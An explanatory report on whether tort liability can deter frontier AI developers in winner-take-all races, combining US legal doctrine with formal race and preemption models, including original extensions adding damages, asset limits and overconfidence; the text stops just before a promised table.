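# Winner-take-all prizes and expected liability in economic models of AI races

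## How liability is meant to deter, and why a race might defeat it

Under tort liability, a court in a civil case can order those who harm others to compensate them. Economists are more interested in how liability deters harm. A firm that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them. Several legal scholars want to use that incentive to govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are competing to build.

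Competition makes it hard to assess whether liability would deter AI companies. If the winner of the race stands to gain an enormous amount, a company may give little weight to the prospect of a lawsuit some years later. Liability might even do harm by slowing the firms that worry about lawsuits while others pull ahead.

### Paying for accidents

Suppose a demolition firm's blasting has a 15 percent chance of wrecking a neighbour's building worth 300. Protective screens costing 10 would cut the chance to 5 percent, reducing the expected loss from 45 to 15. The screens would therefore leave the firm and its neighbour better off by 20 in total. A firm that never has to pay for the building saves 10 by leaving the screens off, but a firm that must pay for it faces an expected cost of 25 with the screens and 45 without, so it puts them up.

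Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a person who loses a hand to a neighbour's pet tiger can expect compensation however careful the neighbour was, as can a person harmed by rubble from dynamite. Under negligence, the firm pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. On the usual economic reading, reasonable care includes screens that cost 10 and avert 30 in harm. A firm that omits them can expect to owe at least 30, so it again puts them up.

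The rules differ over who bears the remaining expected loss of 15. Under negligence, the neighbour does, because the firm took reasonable care. Suppose the job is worth only 20 to the firm. After paying for the screens, the firm gains 10 and takes the job, although it and the neighbour together lose an expected 5. Under strict liability, the firm would also bear the expected loss of 15 and would turn the job down. Negligence therefore affects how carefully a firm acts, while strict liability also affects whether and how often it acts. For an AI developer, the equivalent choice might be whether to train or release a model this year.

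All this assumes that the injurer pays. Expected liability is the probability of harm, times the probability that a court makes the firm pay, times the amount the court can collect. If only one victim in four wins a case, the screens save the demolition firm 7.5 under strict liability, which is less than they cost. If victims always win but the firm owns only 80, the screens save it a tenth of 80, or 8, which is also less than they cost. Either shortfall alone is enough to keep the firm from using the screens.

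### What a plaintiff would have to prove

How often an AI developer would have to pay depends on what its victims must show. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) gives a long account of the US position. Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to these companies today. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, lists its elements as duty, breach, causation and damages, and a claim can fail on any one of them.

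The duty of care covers bodily injury and property damage, but it covers purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan concludes that if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer under existing doctrine. When a third party misuses a model, the victim must usually also show that the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts in different states may disagree about what is foreseeable.

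Evidence of racing can help a plaintiff prove breach, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google product by one day, and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly. The allegation is unproven, but it shows how rushing a release could raise a company's expected liability for negligence.

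Causation is harder to prove, because the plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness, not just its model, caused the injury. A plaintiff who proves that the company skipped a round of testing must also show that the testing would have led it to withhold or fix the model. Ramakrishnan thinks this obstacle is smaller than it looks, because courts often relax the burden once they have strong evidence of fault. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeal, the court allowed a finding of causation where a negligent act had raised the chance of a certain kind of accident and that kind of accident had followed.

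Product liability law, which does not always require proof of negligence, might make a plaintiff's case easier to win, but courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. A federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot does. Even if other courts agree, the doctrine covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. It does not cover a model that escapes from a developer's own servers or is stolen from them, and a developer in a hurry may well run its riskiest systems in-house first.

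Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence can cover the decision to build or release a dangerous system. Weil expects courts to ask only whether an AI company followed established safety practice, just as they ask whether a driver who hit a pedestrian was drunk or speeding, and not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long been willing to call an activity negligent when nobody can do it without unreasonable danger. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a company that argued nobody could have predicted its model's behaviour. If Weil is right, current law barely affects the most important choice in a race, which is how soon to go ahead.

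### The argument that a race defeats liability

The prize in a race is the value to a developer of finishing first rather than later. A race is winner-take-all when the first to finish gets all or nearly all of the prize. Suppose the earlier example has a prize of 1,000 and the precaution is a month of extra testing. The test still costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 30, but it also lowers the developer's chance of finishing first by five percentage points, which costs the developer another 50 in expectation. A developer that would pay in full for every injury still skips the test, because testing would cost it 60 and save it only 30 in expected liability. But most of the 50 is not a loss to society, because the rival gains most of what the developer loses. If the rival is about as careful and its product about as useful, society is still better off with the test.

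The full argument adds limits on what courts can collect, and differences between firms:

1. Finishing first is worth far more than finishing second.
2. Safety costs speed.
3. What a court can collect has an upper bound.
4. Expected liability is therefore small beside the prize.
5. Liability weighs most on careful firms with assets.
6. It therefore passes the lead to reckless firms.

Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that liability is futile, and premises 5 and 6 support the claim that it is harmful. These claims are in tension, because a threat too small to change anyone's behaviour cannot make a careful firm lose its lead. Both can hold only if expected liability is negligible for some developers and substantial for others, so the combined argument depends heavily on premise 5.

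Premise 1 fails if the runner-up also does well, or if leads do not last. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model, and that open-source models from China would have them within a year and a half. A lead that short looks more like an ordinary product cycle than a winner-take-all race. People who accept the premise usually think the race ends later, with a system that would give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a capability lead so large that rivals, and perhaps governments, could no longer constrain the owner.

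Premise 2 fails only if developers can make systems safer with little delay or customers will pay more for safe ones. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, a series of newsletter essays on AI policy, some supporters of liability hope it will set off this kind of competition, a "race to the top" in safety and security. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues more cautiously that liability will mostly push developers to cut risk where they can do so substantially without giving up much benefit, and that where they have to slow down, slowing down is often what society should want. Even if that is true of the industry as a whole, a company that slows down alone may still fall behind its rivals.

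The bound in premise 3 matters because a developer's assets and insurance plainly would not cover the harm from a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release. He thinks negligence does somewhat better, because extra precautions might persuade a jury to find the company not liable, though how much better depends on whether juries notice the precautions and give credit for them. He also worries that a company already facing a ruinous judgment may speed up, hoping to earn enough to survive it, since it has little left to lose.

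Premise 4 can fail even when the prize is vast. A developer deciding on another month of testing weighs how much the month would reduce its chance of winning against how much it would reduce its expected liability. With a year's lead, the month barely reduces its chance of winning, so even modest expected damages can be enough to justify the testing. Lawsuits can also deter companies by harming their reputations. Ramakrishnan quotes a survey of the research according to which several empirical studies found that this harm deterred companies more than the money did. Delay, however, weakens deterrence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and by then the race may be over.

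Premise 5 depends heavily on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule that courts apply accurately, only careless firms pay damages. Under strict liability, a careful firm also pays for accidents it could not prevent, while a careless rival may be judgment-proof, owning too little to pay the damages it causes. The premise would fail if reckless developers were as rich as careful ones, though differences in belief could then have a similar effect to differences in wealth. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like a winner's curse, in which the companies that deploy most eagerly are those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. Such firms discount the threat of damages because they do not expect to cause harm.

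On premise 6, a careful firm that is far enough ahead can still finish first despite the delay. The leader also stays ahead if the same rule slows its rivals equally, though a strict regime in one country may push development to another.

### How central should tort law be?

van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law "an important, albeit subsidiary, role". If they had to choose, they would probably take administrative regulation over it. Their reasons include the difficulty of tracing an injury to a particular model, the ceiling that a company's resources put on damages, and the slowness of case law. They also think strict liability could discourage useful work, because developers do not capture all the benefits of what they build. They still want lawsuits in the background. Judges can consider each case on its merits when regulators fall behind the technology, and an industry may find dozens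 of state courts harder to capture than one agency. Competition comes into their case early on, in the observation that one company's irresponsible practices may weaken the incentive of others to behave well.

Weil thinks the core problem is instead that training and deploying frontier systems creates risks for people who have no say, while developers and their customers take most of the gains. The textbook remedy for such an externality is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax works for carbon because regulators can measure emissions but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He expects AI risk to be hard to measure in advance and the harm to be comparatively easy to trace, which suits liability. Strict liability in particular would give companies a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. To address the objection about slowness,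 he asks legislatures to set the rules in advance. To address the one about overconfident firms, he would require insurance, so that a more cautious party has to approve the risk. Because some damages would be too large to collect, he also proposes punitive damages for near misses.

Ramakrishnan, one of the three co-authors, has since moved further from liability. In a September 2024 Wall Street Journal opinion piece, Ramakrishnan recommended building on tort law and said command-and-control regulation might be premature. By 2026 Ramakrishnan considered advance regulation urgent, because dangerous capabilities were emerging and the fear of lawsuits discouraged companies from investigating their own risks.

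Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that "winner-take-all race dynamics" may distort the market in ways not fully explained by developers' failure to pay for the risks they impose on others. In his example, a developer publishes details that help laggards catch up, the leader rushes its system in response, and that system hurts someone. No court would hold the first developer responsible. For such problems, Weil suggests antitrust exemptions and international coordination as additions to a framework still centred on liability.

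Whether that ordering is right depends on the size of the prize. Weil tells critics worried about innovation that, if AI is as promising as they think, developers will still have a very strong incentive to invest even after paying for all the risk they create. Someone who accepts premise 1 would agree, but would conclude that such a strong incentive will also still lead developers to cut corners. Neither Weil nor van der Merwe and colleagues estimate the prize, so it is unclear whether the race adds only a little to the problem of unpaid risk or accounts for most of it.

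## Adding liability to a simple race between two developers

Whether the threat of damages can slow a race depends on how large the damages are relative to the prize, and a small formal model makes this comparison exact. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which precautions slow a team down and the fastest team wins everything. Several later papers build on its model. The original model doesn't include liability, but damages are easy to add.

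### The race without courts

Each team has a capability, which measures how fast it could build advanced AI if it took no precautions. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety, because the winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

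If the winner's system works, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and a loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A disaster leaves every team with 0. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one has a lead of 0.3, so it can choose 0.3 more safety than the follower and still finish first. Suppose also that e = 1, which makes losing worth nothing. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and it will do so because winning that way is worth about 0.2. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety, and both teams keep cutting until the follower reaches 0. The leader then chooses 0.3 and wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

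With less enmity, the cuts stop sooner. When the leader chooses s, the follower can win by going just below s − lead, and winning is then worth about s − lead. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower accepts second place if s − lead is no more than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is no more than lead/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = lead/e,

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, it chooses 0.6. To overtake, the follower would have to drop below 0.3, and it can already expect 0.3 from losing. Two exactly level rivals choose no safety at all unless e is 0, and disaster is certain.

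To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and some maximum. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and explain what the maximum means: the higher it is, the smaller the share of its score a team typically has to give up to be safe. With a maximum of 2, the original formulas give these chances of disaster:

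| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. More surprisingly, so does ignorance of rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if all its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often.

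Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so the team with the best score usually, but not always, wins. They find that public information is riskier than private information when small leads nearly decide the race, and safer when luck matters more. Their examples include the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed the United States that it was in a close race and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent.

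In the original model, adding teams usually raises the risk because it narrows the typical gap between the two most capable teams. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and the maximum capability is high, because adding teams then makes a low-capability winner less likely.

Recent papers reach different conclusions about how the number of competitors affects risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk, because a fixed pool of resources shifts from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies players who compete in an activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold.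 The danger arises once there are at least two players, but adding more makes the activity less reckless.

### Adding damages

The following extension adds a court to the two-team race with public information. It is original to this report, but the algebra is short enough to check by hand.

Here e = 1, so a loser gets nothing whether or not the winner's system works. The prize stays at 1, so every sum is a fraction of the prize. After a disaster, the winner keeps a share k of the prize (the retained share) and pays an average of L in damages. L already accounts for the chance of escaping payment, so the developer's expected liability is (1 − s)L.

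In the original model k is 0. Bova and colleagues point out that the model can describe disasters short of extinction, such as widespread damage to critical infrastructure. Giving every firm 0 then implies that the disaster hurts all firms equally, as it might if governments responded by banning the technology. Most harms that end in a lawsuit would probably cost the winner less than that. A developer whose model helped criminals shut down a hospital network might still own the best model on the market, so its k could be close to 1.

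Winning with safety s is now worth

s + (1 − s)(k − L).

A loser gets 0. Break-even safety, b, is the lowest level of safety at which winning is still at least as good as losing. Setting the expression above equal to 0 and solving for s gives

b = (L − k)/(1 − k + L)

when L is greater than k. When L is equal to k or smaller, winning is worth at least 0 even with no precautions, so b is 0.

A follower has no reason to overtake at a safety below b, because it would lose money by winning. If both developers face the same k and L, the follower therefore stops cutting at b, and the leader chooses lead + b, up to the maximum of 1. (The game has other equilibria, in which the follower picks a safety below b and counts on losing. Even a little luck in the race rules these out, since the follower might then win.)

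| Retained share, k | Damages, L | Break-even safety, b | Safety of a leader with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 47% |

Break-even safety, b, depends only on the difference between damages, L, and the retained share of the prize, k. If x = L − k, then b = x/(1 + x). For example, damages of 0.1 with nothing retained give the same break-even safety as damages of 0.6 with half the prize retained.

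### Damages smaller than the retained share

In the third row of the table, a developer that causes a disaster pays 40 percent of the value of the prize, but this does not change either developer's behaviour. Even if disaster were certain, the winner would keep half the prize, pay 40 percent of its full value and be left with 10 percent, while the loser would get nothing. Two evenly matched developers will therefore keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until neither takes any, just as they would without liability.

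Damages start to raise safety once they exceed the share of the prize that the winner keeps after a disaster, but with diminishing returns. Evenly matched developers choose a safety level of 0.5 if damages exceed that share by an amount equal to the prize. The excess has to be 9 times the prize for them to choose 0.9, and 99 times the prize for 0.99.

Even a court that always collected full compensation would not make level rivals safe. Suppose a disaster destroys the prize and does further damage of 1 to other people, and the winner has to pay for all of it. Then k = 0, L = 1 and b = 0.5, so the rivals run a 50 percent risk of disaster. A single developer with no rival would choose total safety and collect the whole prize, because in this model safety only slows it down. Level rivals cut safety until the damages the winner expects to pay equal the prize it expects to keep. Full compensation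 does at least stop them from going below this break-even level, where the expected harm to other people would exceed the winner's expected prize.

Less enmity makes damages more effective. For level rivals with any value of e above 0, the same reasoning gives a safety of (L − k)/(e − k + L) when L is greater than k. With k = 0 and L = 0.1, safety is 0.09 at e = 1 but 0.17 at e = 0.5, because a developer that gains something from coming second is quicker to give up. Armstrong and colleagues mention, but do not analyse, teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph. For such teams, with e = 2, the same damages would produce a safety of only 0.05. Enmity does not change the level at which damages begin to matter. At zero safety, disaster is certain and a loser gets nothing, so a level rival will still cut safety to zero unless L is greater than k.

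### What a leader does with its lead

A developer that is clearly ahead, by contrast, adds safety until it has used up its lead, because each extra unit of safety raises the value of winning by 1 − k + L. This is true even without liability, as long as the winner would lose some of its prize in a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and k = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 whether L is 0 or 0.4.

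Liability makes no difference in that example because safety only slows the leader, who is fast enough to win anyway. In practice, precautions also cost money. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds of development and assumes that safe developers both move more slowly and pay a cost that unsafe ones avoid.

Suppose total safety costs 0.3 in money, partial safety costs proportionately less, and the leader is so far ahead that no rival can catch it. The leader's retained share is 0.9. Without liability, total safety is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the leader. Taking no precautions is worth 0.9, even though it makes disaster certain, so the leader takes none. With damages of 0.3, taking no precautions is worth only 0.6, so the leader switches to total safety. These damages are a third of the retained share, far too small to affect a race between evenly matched rivals.

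The ordinary economics of deterrence therefore still applies to a developer with a comfortable lead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) takes the compatible view that, in a race to stay ahead, a larger lead gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed.

The race model also leaves out the rewards that a safe developer can get from customers and a good reputation, and Askell and colleagues add the benefit of avoiding burdensome regulation. These benefits lower the net cost of precautions, so smaller damages would be enough to persuade a leader to take them. But customers can reward safety only if they can see it, and Askell and colleagues doubt that many buyers could judge a complex machine-learning system. A company also has less commercial reason to prevent harm to bystanders, who don't buy its product, so tort law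 may matter most for them.

### The most a firm can lose

After a disaster, the most a court can collect is the retained share k plus the developer's other assets, which can be written as a, again as a fraction of the prize. L is therefore at most k + a. Damages can exceed the retained share by at most a, and so

b is at most a/(1 + a).

If a developer's other assets are worth a tenth of the prize, the ceiling on its safety is 0.09. If they are worth as much as the prize, the ceiling is 0.5. Neither the size of the disaster nor the retained share affects this ceiling. Punitive damages have no effect once the award would already take everything the developer owns. For liability alone to bring level rivals to a safety of 0.9, each would need other assets worth nine times the prize.

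The ceiling also assumes that the developer always pays. If k = 0.5 and a = 1, a court can collect up to 1.5. When it always collects that amount, b is 0.5. If the developer escapes half the time, because victims cannot prove causation or the company settles for little, L is 0.75 and b falls to 0.2. If it escapes two times in three, L is 0.5, which equals the retained share, and b is 0. Uncertain enforcement weakens deterrence more when the retained share is large, because the developer keeps that share whenever a claim fails.

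All these figures are for two rivals with equal assets. If one has fewer assets, its break-even safety can be lower, and liability may then affect who wins.

### When nobody knows exactly who is ahead

The finding that moderate damages have no effect depends on both developers knowing their exact positions in the race. A tiny cut in safety can then turn a certain loss into a certain win, and damages smaller than the retained share cannot outweigh that gain.

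In the case where teams know nobody's capability, a small cut raises the chance of winning only slightly. Write μ for the maximum capability and suppose two developers choose the same safety, s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s + (1 − s)(k − L). The cut also lowers the value of winning by ε(1 − k + L), which matters in the half of races that the developer would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

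s = μ/2 + (L − k)/(1 − k + L),

within the limits of 0 and 1. The last term is the formula for break-even safety, but it can now be negative, and damages matter even then.

With μ = 1 and k = 0.5, developers choose no safety without liability. Damages of 0.4 raise safety to 0.39, although they had no effect when evenly matched developers knew their relative positions. Damages of 1 raise safety to 0.83. In this example, liability starts to raise safety when L reaches about a sixth of the prize.

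Luck in who wins the race has much the same effect as ignorance. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a contest success function, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability of winning. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does something similar with arrival dates. Under such a formula, a small cut in safety again improves the odds of winning only slightly, so damages below the retained share can affect how much safety a developer chooses.

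The model of liability in a patent race in Baumann and Heine's paper *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* supports this. Firms choose how hard to push for an early launch. Pushing harder brings the expected launch date forward, but it costs more and makes the product more likely to injure buyers. The first firm to succeed gets a monopoly and the others get nothing. Pushing harder raises a firm's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Every firm pushes less hard when damages are higher and harder when it has more competitors.

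In Baumann and Heine's model, the winner keeps the full price of its product after an accident, so k is effectively 1. Buyers value the product at more than the harm it might do, so compensatory damages are smaller than the product's value, but they still slow the race. Baumann and Heine think compensation alone may not slow it enough, and they suggest punitive damages to offset the pressure of competition. However, firms in their model can always pay. If compensatory damages already take everything a firm owns, adding punitive damages has no further effect.

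Frontier developers only partly know where they stand, because they can test a rival's released models but not the ones it still keeps in-house. This suggests that the strongest version of the result, in which damages below k have no effect at all, is too pessimistic for most of a real race. It could still describe the last stage, if both developers can see that they are close and that one more shortcut would decide the winner.

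In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. A model in which each firm chooses its safety level only once cannot show this effect. Uncertainty about capabilities may therefore make a given threat of damages more effective, but it may also make any understanding between the rivals less stable.

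### Attitudes to risk

The analysis so far assumes that developers are risk-neutral, meaning that they treat a 10 percent chance of losing 10 as equivalent to losing 1. A company that fears ruin would be more careful. Suppose a disaster would cost the developer everything it owns, and it values wealth at its square root, a common way for economists to represent caution. A loser keeps its assets, a, while a successful winner has 1 + a, including the prize of 1. Break-even safety is then the square root of a/(1 + a). Caution raises it from 0.5 to 0.71 when assets equal the prize, and from 0.09 to 0.30 when they are a tenth of the prize.

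The gap between 0.09 and 0.30 is large enough to matter, and such gaps are proportionally larger for developers with fewer assets. But some founders may seek risk, accepting long odds for a chance at the largest prize in history. If a developer cares about the square of its wealth instead of the square root, its break-even safety is 0.25 when its assets equal the prize and less than 0.01 when they are a tenth of it. The same liability judgment could therefore deter one management team and barely affect another, even if their companies had identical balance sheets.

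### A race without a finish

The race in the model also has a single endpoint, and each developer makes only one choice about safety. Askell and colleagues consider the case for a definite endpoint speculative and suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also note that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

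Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no finish line. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does, and either can pause. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with the gap. If the risk is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint between equally capable firms is not. At intermediate risk, either can be an equilibrium, and at high risk, the firms hold back. The threat that a rival will race later can help keep a firm from racing now.

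Their disaster already takes everything the firms would have earned, so it resembles k = 0. They do not model liability. If a disaster took only part of those earnings, damages would raise the cost to the firm that caused it. That might make restraint possible where only racing had been stable, but two firms that expect each other to race may still do so.

Splitting one large prize across a series of smaller races also raises the ceiling on break-even safety. If a developer's other assets are worth a tenth of the single prize, its ceiling is 0.09. If the same total is split into ten equal prizes in ten successive races, the developer's assets are as large as the first prize, so its ceiling in the first race is 0.5. The developer also has a further reason for care, because it would lose the chance to compete for the other nine prizes if a judgment ruined it. If it wins the first race without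 a disaster, it enters the second with twice the assets and a ceiling of about 0.67.

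## When both rivals suffer the catastrophe: liability in models of early deployment

Developers in a race choose when to deploy as well as how much safety to give up. Economists call a contest over timing a preemption game if each player would like to wait but would rather move first than second. For example, a developer might want another year to test a system but release it now because a rival could release its own next month. In the standard analysis, the players move their dates earlier until being first is worth no more than being second.

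A company that cannot undo an investment usually has more reason to wait for better information the more it could lose. But Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026) that even a very large potential catastrophe will not necessarily hold back a race if it would hit both rivals.

### Why the shared loss cancels

Tan's model has two players, which could be companies or states, competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and the system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Whoever deploys first is the leader. If the system is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

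leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player is indifferent between the two roles when these are equal. The expected loss (1 − π)D is in both, so it cancels, and the remaining terms give

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

Above this threshold, each player would rather lead than follow, and Tan concludes that one of them deploys. The size of the catastrophe does not affect the threshold.

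Suppose I = 1, π = 0.9, D = 100 and S = 0, so that the winner takes everything. The deployment threshold is then 1.1. If V = 5, the leader expects 4.5 from the prize, loses an expected 10 from the catastrophe and pays 1 to deploy, for an expected net loss of 6.5. It still deploys, because a follower would have an expected loss of 10. Leading has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is 12.2 here. Tan calls the range from 1.1 to 12.2 the "suicide region". If D were 300, the region would extend to 34.4. As in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers may race at an expected loss.

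Tan's algebra contains two errors that do not affect his conclusion. The upper threshold minus the lower one increases with D, but Tan reverses the subtraction in Proposition 3. His condition for the region to exist also contains V, which should not appear. The correct condition is (1 − π)D > SI/(1 − 2S), which always holds when S = 0 and there is any risk of catastrophe.

The probability of a catastrophe still matters, even though its size doesn't. If π falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 1.1 to 2 because the leader is less likely to get the prize. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not slow the race by itself. That follows if the disaster only raises developers' estimate of D. If it also convinces them that their own systems are less safe than they thought, they will require a somewhat larger prize.

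The cancellation also requires the follower to suffer as much as the leader. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back survives, so a more destructive war does deter a first strike. If the follower suffered only 90 percent of the leader's loss, the threshold in the example would be 2.2. Most harms that lead to lawsuits today hurt a developer's customers or bystanders but not its rivals, so Tan's result applies mainly to far larger disasters.

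### A liability that only the leader pays

Tan then adds a private liability, D_private, which the leader pays if its system proves unsafe. The follower never pays it, so it does not cancel, and the threshold becomes

V = (I + (1 − π)D_private)/(π(1 − 2S)).

In the example, a liability of 10 raises the threshold from 1.1 to 2.2.

Tan also considers a social planner who adds up both players' payoffs. The planner counts the catastrophe twice and, when S = 0, deploys only if V is above (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 23.3. The private threshold equals the planner's when D_private = 2D, or 200 in the example. A liability of 10 closes only 5 percent of the gap between 1.1 and 23.3.

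The textbook remedy for harm to others would set the liability at D, the harm to the rival. Here it must be 2D because it also has to replace the deterrent effect of the leader's own loss of D. That loss does not deter a leader that expects its rival to cause the same loss anyway, since it gains nothing by holding back. Tan's planner also considers only the two players. If the catastrophe did another 500 of harm to the rest of the world, the required liability would be 700.

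The doubling depends on who receives the money. In Tan's model the follower gets none of it, whereas in a tort case the defendant pays the victim. Suppose the leader had to pay its rival 100 in compensation. In a catastrophe, the leader would then lose 200 and the follower nothing, which is the difference of 200 that the 2D rule requires. Tan does not say so, but his equations imply that ordinary compensation for every victim would delay deployment until the planner's threshold. In practice, much of a rival's loss might be lost business, which negligence law rarely covers.

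### What triggers the payment

No court would be left to award damages after an existential catastrophe. Tan therefore wants developers to lock up money before they deploy, for example in an escrow account. In his text, a developer forfeits the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his equation, however, the developer loses the deposit only with probability 1 − π, as if forfeiture depended on a failure.

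If a developer without a certificate were sure to lose its deposit, the threshold would be (I + D_private)/(π(1 − 2S)). A deposit of 10 would raise it to 12.2, compared with 2.2 under Tan's equation, and reaching the planner's threshold would take a deposit of 20 instead of 200. Tan concedes that nobody could post 2D, since twice the cost of global ruin is more than any company or state owns. The scheme in his text would need much less money, but it is in effect a fine for skipping certification. A developer with a certificate would pay nothing even if its system later caused a disaster, so the scheme would work only as well as the certifier did.

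Tan also concedes that a leader might rationally give up its deposit for total dominance, which is why he would combine liability with some sharing of the prize. In his equations, a prize large enough to outweigh a liability of 2D is also large enough for the planner to approve deployment. The concession is more worrying if the winner gains partly at the loser's expense. Tan writes that the loser would forfeit its sovereignty, but when S = 0 his follower has a payoff of zero if the leader's system works. If the follower instead lost 10, each player would have more reason to lead, the planner would value deployment less, and the required liability would rise from 200 to 380.

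Tan argues that liability can deter even existential disasters, although nobody could collect damages afterwards. He assumes that developers face Knightian uncertainty, meaning they cannot put reliable probabilities on outcomes, so they cannot tell whether a failure would be survivable. He also argues that survivable and existential failures come from the same underlying misalignment, so a developer that takes care to avoid one also reduces the risk of the other. A common cause is plausible, but a developer might fix only the failures for which it could be punished.

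The appeal to uncertainty is weaker, because liability's effect depends on how a developer handles not knowing the odds. Suppose it thinks π could be anything from 0.5 to 0.99. A liability of 10 raises its threshold from 2 to 12 if it plans for the worst case, but only from 1.0 to 1.1 if it plans for the best. The developers keenest to deploy are probably closer to planning for the best case. A deposit that a developer is certain to lose avoids this problem, since its deterrent effect does not depend on beliefs about disaster.

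### Developers that think they are safer

If a developer believes that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, D no longer cancels. With S = 0, the advantage of leading over following becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", meaning the catastrophe that the developer believes it will prevent by deploying before a less careful rival. He attributes this reasoning to several executives, including Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to rivals whose AI he considered misaligned.

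The premium can be large even when the perceived difference in safety is small. In the example, a developer that thinks it is one percentage point safer than its rival has a threshold of about zero, so it would deploy a system with almost no commercial value. In this case, a larger potential catastrophe speeds up deployment. If the developer is right, the world is safer when it goes first than when its rival does. But both developers can believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one is wrong.

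Liability is a poor remedy for such beliefs, because overconfidence makes a developer both keener to lead and less afraid of damages. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.8. The premium is 10, and it takes a liability of 100 to cancel it. If the developer puts its own chance at 0.99, the premium is 19 and the liability has to be 1,900, because the developer thinks it will almost never have to pay.

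### When both could wait

Tan compares leading with following. The table adds a third possibility to the example, that nobody deploys yet. If both players rush, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first pays the cost of deployment.

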